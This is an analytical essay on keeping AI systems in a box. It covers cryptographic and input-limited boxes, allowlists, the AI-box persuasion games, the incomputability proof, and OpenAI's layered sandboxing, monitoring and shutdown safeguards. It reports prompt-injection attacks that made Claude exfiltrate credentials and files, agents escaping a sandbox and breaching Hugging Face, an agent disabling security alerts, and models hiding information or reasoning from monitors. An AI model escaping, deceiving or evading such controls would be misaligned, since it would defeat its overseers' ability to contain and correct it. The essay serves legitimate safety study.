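Additions and multiplications of single bits are enough to build any computation, so a cipher that allows unlimited use of both lets any program run on encrypted data. The computer scientist Craig Gentry showed in 2009 how to build such a cipher, assuming that a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points) is too hard to solve in practice.

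Christiano's box works in five steps:

1. The owners create a public key, which encrypts, and a secret key, which decrypts. They keep the secret key well away from the machine.
2. They use the public key to encrypt the AI's program and all the data it needs.
3. The machine runs the encrypted program, which produces an encrypted answer.
4. The owners delete the AI. A checking program then tests the answer, which is still encrypted, and produces an encrypted verdict of pass or fail.
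5. The holder of the secret key decrypts only the verdict. If it is a pass, the owners can release the answer. If it is a fail, nobody ever reads the answer.

The guarantee is that nobody without the secret key can tell the AI from a harmless program of the same length. Let A be the encrypted AI, B an encrypted harmless program, and T any test that an observer could complete in a practical amount of time. Then

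|P(T is positive for A) − P(T is positive for B)| ≤ ε

where ε is too small to matter. If the AI could signal to someone through the machine's radio waves, then listening for the signal would be a test that told A from B, and the AI would have broken the cipher. The machine's emissions therefore reveal only operations on encrypted data.

The guarantee does not cover the secret key. Someone has to use the key to decrypt the verdict, and the computer that does so has emissions that might give the key away. Christiano suggested that very cautious owners could do this step on a quantum computer, or even destroy the key. The guarantee also assumes that the lattice problem is hard, which nobody has proved.

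The answer is the other way information can get out, and how much it can carry depends on how many different answers would pass the check. Suppose the owners ask for the prime factors of a large number, written in increasing order. Only one answer is correct and a simple program can verify it, so the AI can choose only whether to give it. The owners determine the answer by choosing the question, even though they could not have worked it out themselves, so Lampson's rule for legitimate channels works here after all. If 1,024 different answers would pass, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information.

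Most valuable requests are much less restrictive than this. Thousands of different programs could do the same job, and some might contain hidden flaws. Christiano originally imagined asking a dangerous AI to design a safe one, with an automatic test to certify the result. After readers objected, he agreed that building such a test would probably be extremely difficult and presented the box as a more general way to quarantine dangerous programs.

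The other drawback is that the program runs slowly, because each simple step becomes a long calculation on encrypted data. *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* welcomed Gentry's discovery but warned readers to separate the theoretical from the practical. One hopeful estimate from the discussion of Christiano's proposal was that, with a future cipher, a program might run ten times slower on twenty times as many processors. That is 200 times as much computing, so an answer that normally costs $1 would cost $200. If the program instead ran a million times slower, an answer that normally takes one minute would take almost two years.

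*Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes a later attempt to build a safer cryptographic box, but its encryption schemes work only on quantum computers. Its author expected that even 256 decrypted bits would be too many if people studied them thoroughly, and thought it too dangerous to run a superintelligence even if nobody planned to decrypt anything.

### Limiting what goes in

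Owners can also restrict what a system learns, but researchers disagree about how much this helps. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks this method below resets and nested virtual machines, because a very capable system could deduce a great deal from any question, and its owners could not tell how much they had revealed.

Supporters of what they call input boxing take the opposite view. An agent needs information about its surroundings to control them, as a burglar needs the combination of a safe. They argue that if the owners ration this information strictly enough, the agent cannot do certain things however intelligent it is. Let C be the information it has at the start, i(t) the rate at which it receives more, and o(t) the rate at which it uses information up. The information available at time T is

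I(T) = C + ∫₀ᵀ [i(t) − o(t)] dt

If the easiest escape requires I_X bits of information about the outside, the system should be unable to escape as long as I(T) is less than I_X.

The argument rests on a result by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd about control systems, such as thermostats. They measured disorder as entropy, the number of bits needed to describe a system's exact state. They found that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without that information.

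For current AI systems, the first difficulty is that C is large. Developers train large language models on a substantial part of the internet, so a model contains a great deal of information about computers and people before anyone asks it a question. Restricting its inputs after training affects only i(t). The owners could keep C small by training on much less data, but the model would then be less useful.

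Nobody knows I_X either, and a system with too little information might still escape by luck. If it lacks k bits of a combination, a single guess succeeds with probability 2^−k, which is one in eight for three missing bits and about one in a trillion for 40. If the system learns which guesses failed, it gains information from each one.

Some bits also matter far more than others. A short password can unlock a very long message, so a few bits of input can greatly increase what a system can do. Supporters reply that the system would still have to read the message, and that the box would restrict that too. This is a good answer if the system needs to bring the benefit back into the box, but not if a person outside acts on a single output from the system without needing further instructions.

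The formula also assumes that using information uses it up. A system that has used a password still has it and can reuse it until someone changes it, so subtracting o(t) can underestimate how much information the system has. Dropping that term would give a safer limit, but one that only grows with time.

Input limits are more promising for narrow systems. A model trained only on protein structures has a small C as far as people and computer networks are concerned. Delays can also help, because a system that receives only information at least a day old will be much worse at anything that depends on speed, such as exploiting a stock market. Supporters would also like to withhold only the information useful for escape, which would be far more practical, but they concede that this would lose the guarantee.

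### Allowlists and permitted addresses

Agents that write software or handle documents need to exchange far more than a few bits a day, so their owners usually use an allowlist to restrict which addresses they can reach instead. A program called a proxy sits between the agent and the network and blocks traffic to any address not on the list.

Controlling what information passes works whatever the agent's reasons are. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude, the company's AI model, seemingly routine instructions that included reading the employee's login credentials and sending them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Its training and the company's filters did not help, because the request came from a genuine user and looked normal. Anthropic concluded that the only measures that would have worked were blocking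 the outgoing message and keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach.

However, an allowlist controls where data goes, not what happens to it there. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The allowlist permitted traffic to Anthropic's own servers because the product cannot function without them. The report described an attack in which Claude followed instructions hidden in a file that the user had shared with it, and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because the address was approved, so the data got out even though every part of the box worked as designed.

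Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a grant of capability, because an agent that can reach an address can use every function available there. Even if the list has only one entry, the agent can store files, send messages and fetch web pages if the service at that address offers those functions. The owner of the list may not know about some of them, and the operator of the service can add more at any time.

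Lampson's rule about calling other programs applies here too. Anthropic had good reason to trust that its own servers were not built to steal a customer's files. But those servers accept instructions from anyone with an account, so that trust was not enough. The owner of a box also has to check who else can use a permitted service and whether the agent could use it to pass data to them.

Anthropic fixed the problem by checking each request's credentials as well as its destination. The new check accepts only the credentials issued for that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's account, even if they are going to an approved address. It runs on the user's side, inside the virtual machine, because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish these requests from those of any other customer.

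A limit on the amount of data would have been a poor substitute for this check. Office documents are small, so a cap low enough to stop a few of them from leaving would also have blocked much of the agent's ordinary work. The check is more precise and disrupts the user's work less, but whoever writes it has to understand each permitted service well. Anthropic wrote the faulty proxy itself, and it reports that the widely used isolation software around the proxy was dependable.

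## The case that no useful box can hold a far more capable system

Critics make three arguments against relying on a box to hold a system far more capable than people. The first is that any box loose enough to be useful is too loose to be safe. The second is that the system would talk someone into opening it. The third is a mathematical proof that no program can decide, in every case, whether another program will do harm. Each argument applies to a different part of a box, though people often treat them as one.

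### The dilemma of use

David Chalmers, who raised the problem that Yampolskiy's protocol tries to solve, concluded that a leakproof virtual world for AI, meaning a computer simulation that lets nothing out, is either impossible or pointless. He began with the hopeful idea that developers could create AI inside such a world and study it there before giving it any access to the real one. But he reasoned, as Bostrom also did, that a system is of no use to people who cannot observe it, and that observing it lets information out.

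Chalmers added that information leaking inwards matters. A very capable system that had read human texts could model its observers' psychology and work out what behaviour would lead them to release it, even if it had no way to talk to them. Withholding the texts would help, but the system could still infer something about the people who designed its virtual world from that world's quirks.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI state the dilemma more bluntly in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. The AI would be safe but useless, because it could not cure cancer or invent anything. If the developers ask it to invent a new technology, the invention itself gives the AI a very rich channel to the outside world.

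Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI that may talk to only one person, Alice. To build something no human could have invented, Alice must carry out many steps she does not fully understand, so the AI acts through her. The AI would not need to manipulate her. Even if Alice were incorruptible and followed every procedure, she could still assemble a machine with a hidden function. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking such a machine to understanding one built by advanced aliens with a strong reason to deceive people.

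This argument is convincing for the kind of request they have in mind, but less convincing as a claim about every request, because it assumes that making an answer more useful always makes it more dangerous. That assumption fails if people can check an answer much more easily than they could find it, or if every permitted answer is acceptable. The table compares four requests.

| Request | How people could check the answer | What could still go wrong |
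|---|---|---|
| Which of two acceptable treatments to develop first | They have no need to, since either is acceptable. | The better treatment arrives late. |
| A proof of a stated theorem in a formal language | A short program checks every step. | The program has a flaw, or the choice of proof carries a hidden message. |
| A molecule to treat a disease | Chemists analyse it and doctors run trials. | It causes a harm that the trials do not look for. |
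| A machine based on unfamiliar science | They build it and see what it does. | It has a function that nobody recognises. |

The theorem is the most promising of these. Mathematicians may want to know that a theorem is true even if they never read the proof, so the owners could release only the checking program's verdict, as Christiano's box allows. If the program is correct, a pass means the theorem is true, whatever goals the AI has. The molecule is harder to judge. Trials are good at detecting common side effects that appear within months or years, but they could miss a harm that takes a decade to develop. A hostile system, unlike the makers of an ordinary drug, might have a reason to hide such a harm.

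So some outputs are both useful and reasonably safe, but they are not the ones that make a superintelligence attractive. Its most valuable inventions would belong in the bottom row. Greater capability also makes the problem worse, because the system can answer harder questions while people's ability to check the answers stays about the same.

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that AI companies would accept such narrow uses. They point out that companies already connect their systems to the internet and let them run code because it is profitable, and they expect any company that held back to lose out to a more reckless one. This prediction about companies could be right even if a strict box would work.

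### The AI-box experiments

The best-known objection to boxing is that a far more capable system would persuade its gatekeeper to let it out. A common reply is that a determined person can always say no. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing this reply with a game over private text chat. He played a boxed AI, and the other player was a gatekeeper who could release it. They had to talk for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper did not release the AI, Yudkowsky paid a small sum.

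He played Nathan Russell for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both of them let him out. The only rules they had agreed on were the minimum time and secrecy. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller set of rules, which he said he had already followed voluntarily:

- The AI player may not offer the gatekeeper money or make threats outside the game.
- The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly chooses to release the AI. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count, and neither does getting them to accept a dangerous blueprint.
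- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason and may drop out of character.
- The AI player decides the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can supply one that works.
- The gatekeeper may not consult friends or bring in a committee.
- Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree.

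Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, bringing his record to three wins in five games. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Justin Corwin ran 26 similar games. According to the Alignment Forum, he set no time limit and approached the other players himself, whereas Yudkowsky's opponents had come to him. It gives no separate score for Corwin, reporting only that the two men won many but not all of their games. Other people's results are mixed. The gatekeeper lost in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, and the AI player lost in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*. Tuxedage reported one win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*.

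The players have kept most of the transcripts private, including all of Yudkowsky's. He wanted to prevent sceptics from reading a winning argument and deciding that it would not have worked on them. But the secrecy also prevents anyone else from judging whether the argument would have worked outside a game. For example, a gatekeeper might have given in partly to make a point about the dangers of AI, a motive that a real gatekeeper would not have. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

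The games are evidence against the claim that a person who has firmly decided to refuse will always refuse. At first Yudkowsky's policy was to play only people who favoured boxing and said they could not imagine an AI persuading them, and some of those people let him out. The games cannot show how often people would give in. Yudkowsky won three of five games, and even if his opponents had been a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 95%.

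The game is also harder for the AI than a real box in some ways and easier in others. A real system might have months to talk instead of two hours, could use tricks, and could be far more persuasive than any human player. But giving in during a game releases nothing, and a real gatekeeper would not have to accept the AI's word that its cure worked. A comment on *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* points out that a real gatekeeper could also think about the AI's argument overnight and ask other people about it.

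The ban on committees makes a large difference. In the Guillotine design, five of seven administrators must agree before anyone can loosen the restrictions. If each had a 10% chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that at least five would do so is about one in 5,700. If each had a 60% chance, Yudkowsky's success rate, it would be 42%. Both results depend heavily on independence, and an argument that works on one administrator may work on the rest, especially if they have similar training and discuss it with each other. Yudkowsky suggested games with several gatekeepers but did not have time to run them.

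Owners can also keep the people who read the system's output apart from the people who can release it. To get out, the system would then have to get a reader to persuade a colleague who had never spoken to it. This makes release harder, but the readers can still act on the answers, as Alice does.

### How persuasive current systems are

In the role-playing games, a person stood in for the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested real AI systems, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, most of them from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

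In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the position again. The conversation typically lasted about 14 minutes. To measure persuasion, the researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a chat unrelated to politics.

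Some of the human persuaders were the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 people. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose which policies to debate and were paid to research them. Most of them later returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Every group except the randomly chosen members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

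| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

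The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether an AI could persuade someone to release it from a box. Their participants were paid volunteers who had little at stake and no instructions to resist. A gatekeeper would know that the other party was an AI and would have a rule against releasing it. Shifting someone's view of a policy by 13 points is much easier than getting them to break such a rule. Still, the study used ordinary commercial AI systems that had only 15 minutes, so its results don't set an upper limit on what a far more capable system could do.

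The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters for elections but less for a box, because a gatekeeper who lets the system out and changes their mind the next day may be too late.

The most useful result for the design of boxes is that the AI did no better than the coached debaters when the researchers held it to roughly human length and speed. Without these limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. With them, its effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed people's views more, and participants were poor at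 recognising which claims were false.

Shorter and slower answers were less persuasive, which supports restricting what a system may write. But the restricted AI was still about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters after two days of coaching. A box that allows free text at human speed therefore leaves its gatekeepers exposed to expert persuasion. The experiments did not test far stricter limits, such as yes-or-no answers.

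### The proof that containment is incomputable

A gatekeeper whom nobody could persuade would still need a way to decide whether a system is safe to release. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no program can make this decision correctly in every case. Their argument relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this for every program and input. Running the program is not enough, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

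Let R be a program and D its input, which for a superintelligence would be the state of the world. Alfonseca and colleagues define two functions. Harm(R, D) returns TRUE if running R on D would harm people and FALSE otherwise. This is the harming problem. Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm returns TRUE and lets it run if Harm returns FALSE. They call a system containable only if a control strategy can do both of these things. The proof then works by contradiction:

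1. Suppose that Harm exists and always gives the right answer in a finite time.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T stops, carries out some action that harms people.
3. T cannot harm anyone while it runs, because it is only a calculation with no connection to the outside. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T stops, and does none if T runs forever.
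4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. By step 3,

   Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T stops on input I

5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every program and input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

To apply this result to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and that at least one of its possible actions would harm people. Control depends on Harm, so they conclude that containment is incomputable, meaning that no algorithm can achieve it in every case.

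### Replies to the proof

The reasoning is valid, but the result is narrower than the title *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* suggests. It rules out a single checker that is right about every program, but not a correct verdict on a particular program, as Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives the example of a simple noughts-and-crosses program, which people can verify completely from its code.

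Alfonseca and colleagues respond that such verification works only for very restricted programs, and that a superintelligence built to deal with epidemics or poverty could not be one of them. This point about difficulty is reasonable, but their theorem does not establish it. They illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, which are tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No general method can identify them all. The record holder with five internal states was found in 1989, and when their paper appeared in 2021, nobody had proved that it was unbeatable. An online collaboration proved it in 2024. A particular case of an undecidable problem can therefore have an answer, but this one took 35 years for a program that fits on a single line, and an AI model has billions of adjustable numbers.

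Another reply is that the theorem rules out only a checker that never makes a mistake, whether by allowing a harmful program or by blocking a harmless one. Owners who care only about safety can use a cautious checker that blocks any program it cannot prove harmless. The theorem's proof does not apply to such a checker, because the checker can block HaltHarm without working out whether T stops.

The simplest cautious checker, however, refuses every program, which makes the system as useless as a computer buried in concrete. A better checker would allow some useful programs, but nobody can yet prove much about how a large AI model will behave, so a strict checker would refuse almost all of these models. The theorem therefore supports one part of the dilemma of use, that a perfectly safe automatic checker must sometimes refuse something harmless. It doesn't establish how often that would happen.

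Owners might instead accept a checker that is occasionally wrong. In an early version of their paper, from 2016, Alfonseca and colleagues claimed that containment was impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they claim this only of "total containment" and add that approximate methods could at best achieve a small but nonzero error rate. A small average error rate would protect well against accidents, but much less well against a system that could search for the rare programs on which the checker fails.

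The most important reply for boxing is that isolating a machine, for example in a locked room with no cables, does not require predicting what it will do. Step 3 of the proof itself assumes a perfect box, in which T cannot harm anyone because it is cut off from the outside. If HaltHarm ran in the same isolation, its last step would do no harm either. The proof applies when the owners open the box, or let something out of it, and want a program to determine whether that is safe.

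Rice's theorem, a related result that Alfonseca and colleagues also discuss, does apply to software walls. It implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given kind of behaviour, such as letting data escape. But the builders of a box can choose its software, so they can write a small program designed to be proved correct, as Mickens and colleagues propose for Guillotine's hypervisor. The proof can hold however complicated the AI inside is, provided that it covers everything the AI could do to the wall.

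### Which boxes the arguments threaten

The computability proof has little bearing on physical boxes. It is an obstacle for an informational box that relies on a program to judge whether free text or code is harmful, but not for one that allows only a short list of acceptable answers. The proof also applies at every level of capability, since a student's program can be as hard to predict as a superintelligence's. It therefore cannot explain why a box that holds a weak system would fail against a strong one.

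Persuasion threatens both physical and informational boxes, because a person can be persuaded to unlock a door or change a setting. Fewer people can open a physical box, and opening it takes longer, which gives colleagues time to object. We don't know whether current systems could persuade a trained gatekeeper to release them, and nobody can give a reason why persuasion would fail for a system far beyond human ability.

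Stronger physical barriers do not address the dilemma of use, but informational rules can help by limiting the system to answers that people can check. The dilemma becomes serious when people can no longer check the answers. When that happens depends on the subject as well as the system, and it will probably happen later for mathematics than for biology.

Chalmers thought it almost certain that a system far beyond human intelligence would escape a virtual world if it wanted to. He was more hopeful about earlier systems, and expected that people could observe them for a time without giving them control over the real world if there was little communication in either direction. Yampolskiy is more pessimistic, but he chose to analyse the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, because a solution to it would also cover easier cases. A box that could not hold such a system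 might still hold the weaker ones that people build before it.

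## The case for a box as one safeguard among several

Many people who value boxes have these weaker systems in mind and want a box to work alongside other safeguards. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) ask how to safely test an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work). They expect the first AGI to be an experimental system with bugs. Its developers would have to test it, but a capable system might tamper with the tests, so they would also need to test whether testing was safe.

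One example is a system trained to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game. A capable system might exploit those bugs to raise its score, then look for flaws in the computer that runs the game. A higher score would be reason enough to leave the box, even if the system had no desire for freedom.

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues agree with the critics that containment is not a long-term solution. They see it as a tool for developing systems with more lasting safeguards, value learning and corrigibility. A system with value learning works out what people value and acts on it. A corrigible system helps its creators find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. A system with both properties would not need a box, but Babcock and colleagues think developers are very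 unlikely to build one successfully on the first try.

The dilemma of use is less severe when a box is used for testing, because the team wants to know how the system behaves and does not have to build anything it invents. However, the box must then keep the system from distorting what the team sees, as well as keep it in, or the team will draw the wrong conclusions.

### What a container for testing needs

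Babcock and colleagues list six requirements for a container:

- It blocks unintended channels, including radio signals, deleted files that remain on a disk, and information that survives from one test to the next.
- It protects logs and debugging tools, so that researchers see what the system really computed.
- It supports reliable checks, such as tripwires that the system can neither remove nor examine in detail.
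- It makes tests reproducible, so that researchers can repeat a faulty run exactly and study it.
- It lets researchers restore the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It prevents separate tests on the same hardware from communicating.

Much of this list is about getting trustworthy evidence. An air gap closes many channels, but it does not protect the test data or the hardware. A system in a locked room could still alter the record of its own behaviour and pass a test it should have failed.

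Babcock and colleagues sort containment mechanisms by how much they burden developers. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, and an off switch within easy reach takes even less. Medium containment noticeably reduces the system's performance or makes it harder to develop. Heavy containment severely limits the system's usefulness, for example by allowing it to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. In 2016 they thought light containment was enough for the research of the time, but unlikely to be enough for systems that had shown they could improve themselves.

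Earlier proposals, including Yampolskiy's protocol and Christiano's cryptographic box, were burdensome, and Babcock and colleagues doubted that competitive projects would adopt them. They knew of no research into which less burdensome mechanisms worked best, and they found none that was secure by itself. When they searched a public database of software flaws for the 2017 guidelines, every major sandbox and virtual machine product they looked at had had a critical flaw discovered in the previous two years.

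Babcock and colleagues propose defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. A system would have to break through an inner layer before it could probe the next one out. Intrusion-detection software would watch for the first break so that developers could shut the system down before it got further. They warn that some of a system's outputs could let it skip layers. If it talked an operator into connecting a cable, for instance, it would bypass every layer of software at once.

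### OpenAI's four layers

AI developers typically use several safeguards as complementary layers, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four such layers: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI decided not to rely on sandboxing (the box itself) alone after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Other safeguards can accompany the box. Alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend. Blocking safeguards judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones. Monitoring looks for abnormal behaviour so that staff can investigate and intervene.

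The importance of each layer changes as a model moves from research to release:

| Stage | How people use the model | Safeguards that carry most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation. | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees use it for real work, outside the isolated environment. | Alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring |
| Public release | Outside people and organisations use it. | Alignment, blocking safeguards and investigation of misuse afterwards |

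The box matters most during research because OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. The company runs a research model in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, and surrounds the whole group of computers with a boundary that blocks internet access. In a cloud, software normally enforces such a boundary, so this is probably a three-layer informational box with no air gap.

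When employees start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and tests beforehand the model's alignment and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. This approach resembles Yampolskiy's scale of communication levels and has the same weakness, because good behaviour in a sandbox is limited evidence of how a model will behave with access to a company's source code.

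### What the other layers do that a box cannot

A system that aims to escape its box will keep trying, but alignment training can reduce the number of attempts. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment with the research organisation Apollo Research on covert actions, which are cases where a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. The researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to read rules against such behaviour and reason about them before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

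These figures measure hiding information, so they do not show how much training would reduce escape attempts. Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from models recognising that they were being tested. Still, a thirtyfold reduction is large, and a box could not have produced it.

Blocking safeguards can stop harmful actions that use permitted channels. In the attack on Claude Cowork, a safeguard that examined the agent's actions might have detected that it was sending a user's files to a stranger's account. But such a safeguard has to assess each action, and its assessment can be wrong.

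Monitoring can reveal that a box has failed, which matters because, as Lampson noted, a leak generally leaves no evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system with several stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word), and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

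If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Suppose, hypothetically, that a box fails in one run out of 1,000 and the monitor raises a false alarm in 1% of runs. In 1,000 runs, staff would get about ten false alarms and at most one or two real ones, and they might easily start to assume that every alarm was false. The rule prevents this, though it causes some needless interruptions.

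The best evidence that monitoring can catch a breach comes from September 2026, when an OpenAI model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed records of the July break-in through its new system, which raised an alert at the point about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and over 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI already knew about the July incident when it expanded the system.

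Incident response limits the damage once someone knows about a breach. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service OpenAI introduced in November. A research job needs Control Room's permission each time it requests output from a model. If staff or a monitor cancels the job, Control Room denies further requests, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it denies all requests.

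Those 35 seconds start only when someone gives the order to stop. 日本時事新聞 reports that in the September case, OpenAI stopped the work about two and a half hours after the alert. A faster switch would have made little difference unless people had also decided faster. Response also helps only against harm that takes longer than the response. Staff could interrupt a system copying out a one-terabyte file over several days, but they could not retrieve a password it had already sent. For harm that happens quickly, the owners still depend on the box and on whether the system tries to cause it.

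### The arithmetic of layers

Several imperfect layers can be much safer than one good layer, but only if they fail independently. The figures in this calculation are invented. Suppose that a box fails on average once in 1,000 runs, and that a failure in one run does not affect the others. The probability of at least one failure in 1,000 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

A box that works 99.9% of the time will therefore probably fail at least once. Now add a monitor that misses 10% of the failures, whatever caused them. The chance of an uncaught failure in any one run is 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001, so over 1,000 runs it is

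1 − (1 − 0.0001)^1,000 ≈ 10%

Finally, suppose that a fifth of box failures also disable the monitor, perhaps because both depend on the same server. The monitor misses all of those failures and 10% of the others, which makes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 28% in total. The probability of at least one uncaught failure is then

1 − (1 − 0.00028)^1,000 ≈ 24%

The next table extends this calculation and compares the monitor with a perfect one, which catches every failure that does not disable it.

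| Share of box failures that disable the monitor | Uncaught failure in 1,000 runs, if the monitor misses 10% of the rest | Uncaught failure in 1,000 runs, if it misses none of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| A fifth | 24% | 18% |
| Half | 42% | 39% |
| All | 63% | 63% |

If a fifth of failures disable the monitor, making it perfect in every other respect reduces the risk only from 24% to 18%. Separating it from the box, without otherwise improving it, reduces the risk to 10%. Owners who want to add a safeguard should therefore ask what could make it fail at the same time as their existing ones.

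### How layers fail together

Safeguards can fail together because they share a component. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, the company's messaging service. The agent took this to include the monitoring system's notifications and disabled the security alerts. It apparently misunderstood an ordinary instruction, but it could disable the alerts only because it had access to them.

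Babcock and colleagues wanted containers to combine dissimilar mechanisms, so that a flaw in one would be unlikely to appear in another. They also preferred to put the detection software in the outer layers, where the AI would find it harder to notice or bypass. OpenAI follows similar reasoning with Control Room. Researchers write and change their own programs constantly, so the company put the stopping mechanism in the software that runs the models, where it works regardless of what those programs contain.

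One safeguard can also weaken another. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. If training punished a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the model might learn to hide its intentions without changing its behavior. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore recommends preventing the automated graders used in training from seeing a model's reasoning.

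The system's own ability is the hardest shared cause of failure to remove. A model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in both the sandbox and the monitor. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, which could help defences keep up with the systems they guard. But if the guard and the guarded model were trained similarly, they may share blind spots, just as copies of one oracle might all give the same deceptive answer.

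### Safety cases before training

Someone has to look for these shared weaknesses before a run begins. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument about an activity's risks. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as they are in safety-critical industries that already use them, such as aviation and nuclear power.

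The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* how OpenAI would check it. A colleague looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if someone discovered a flaw that undermined the case.

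The dissenting report is a good place to identify any single fault that would disable two layers, because the people who built them may have overlooked it. However, everyone in this process works for the company that wants the run to go ahead. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release, where OpenAI relies less on the box.

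### If the other layers are weak too

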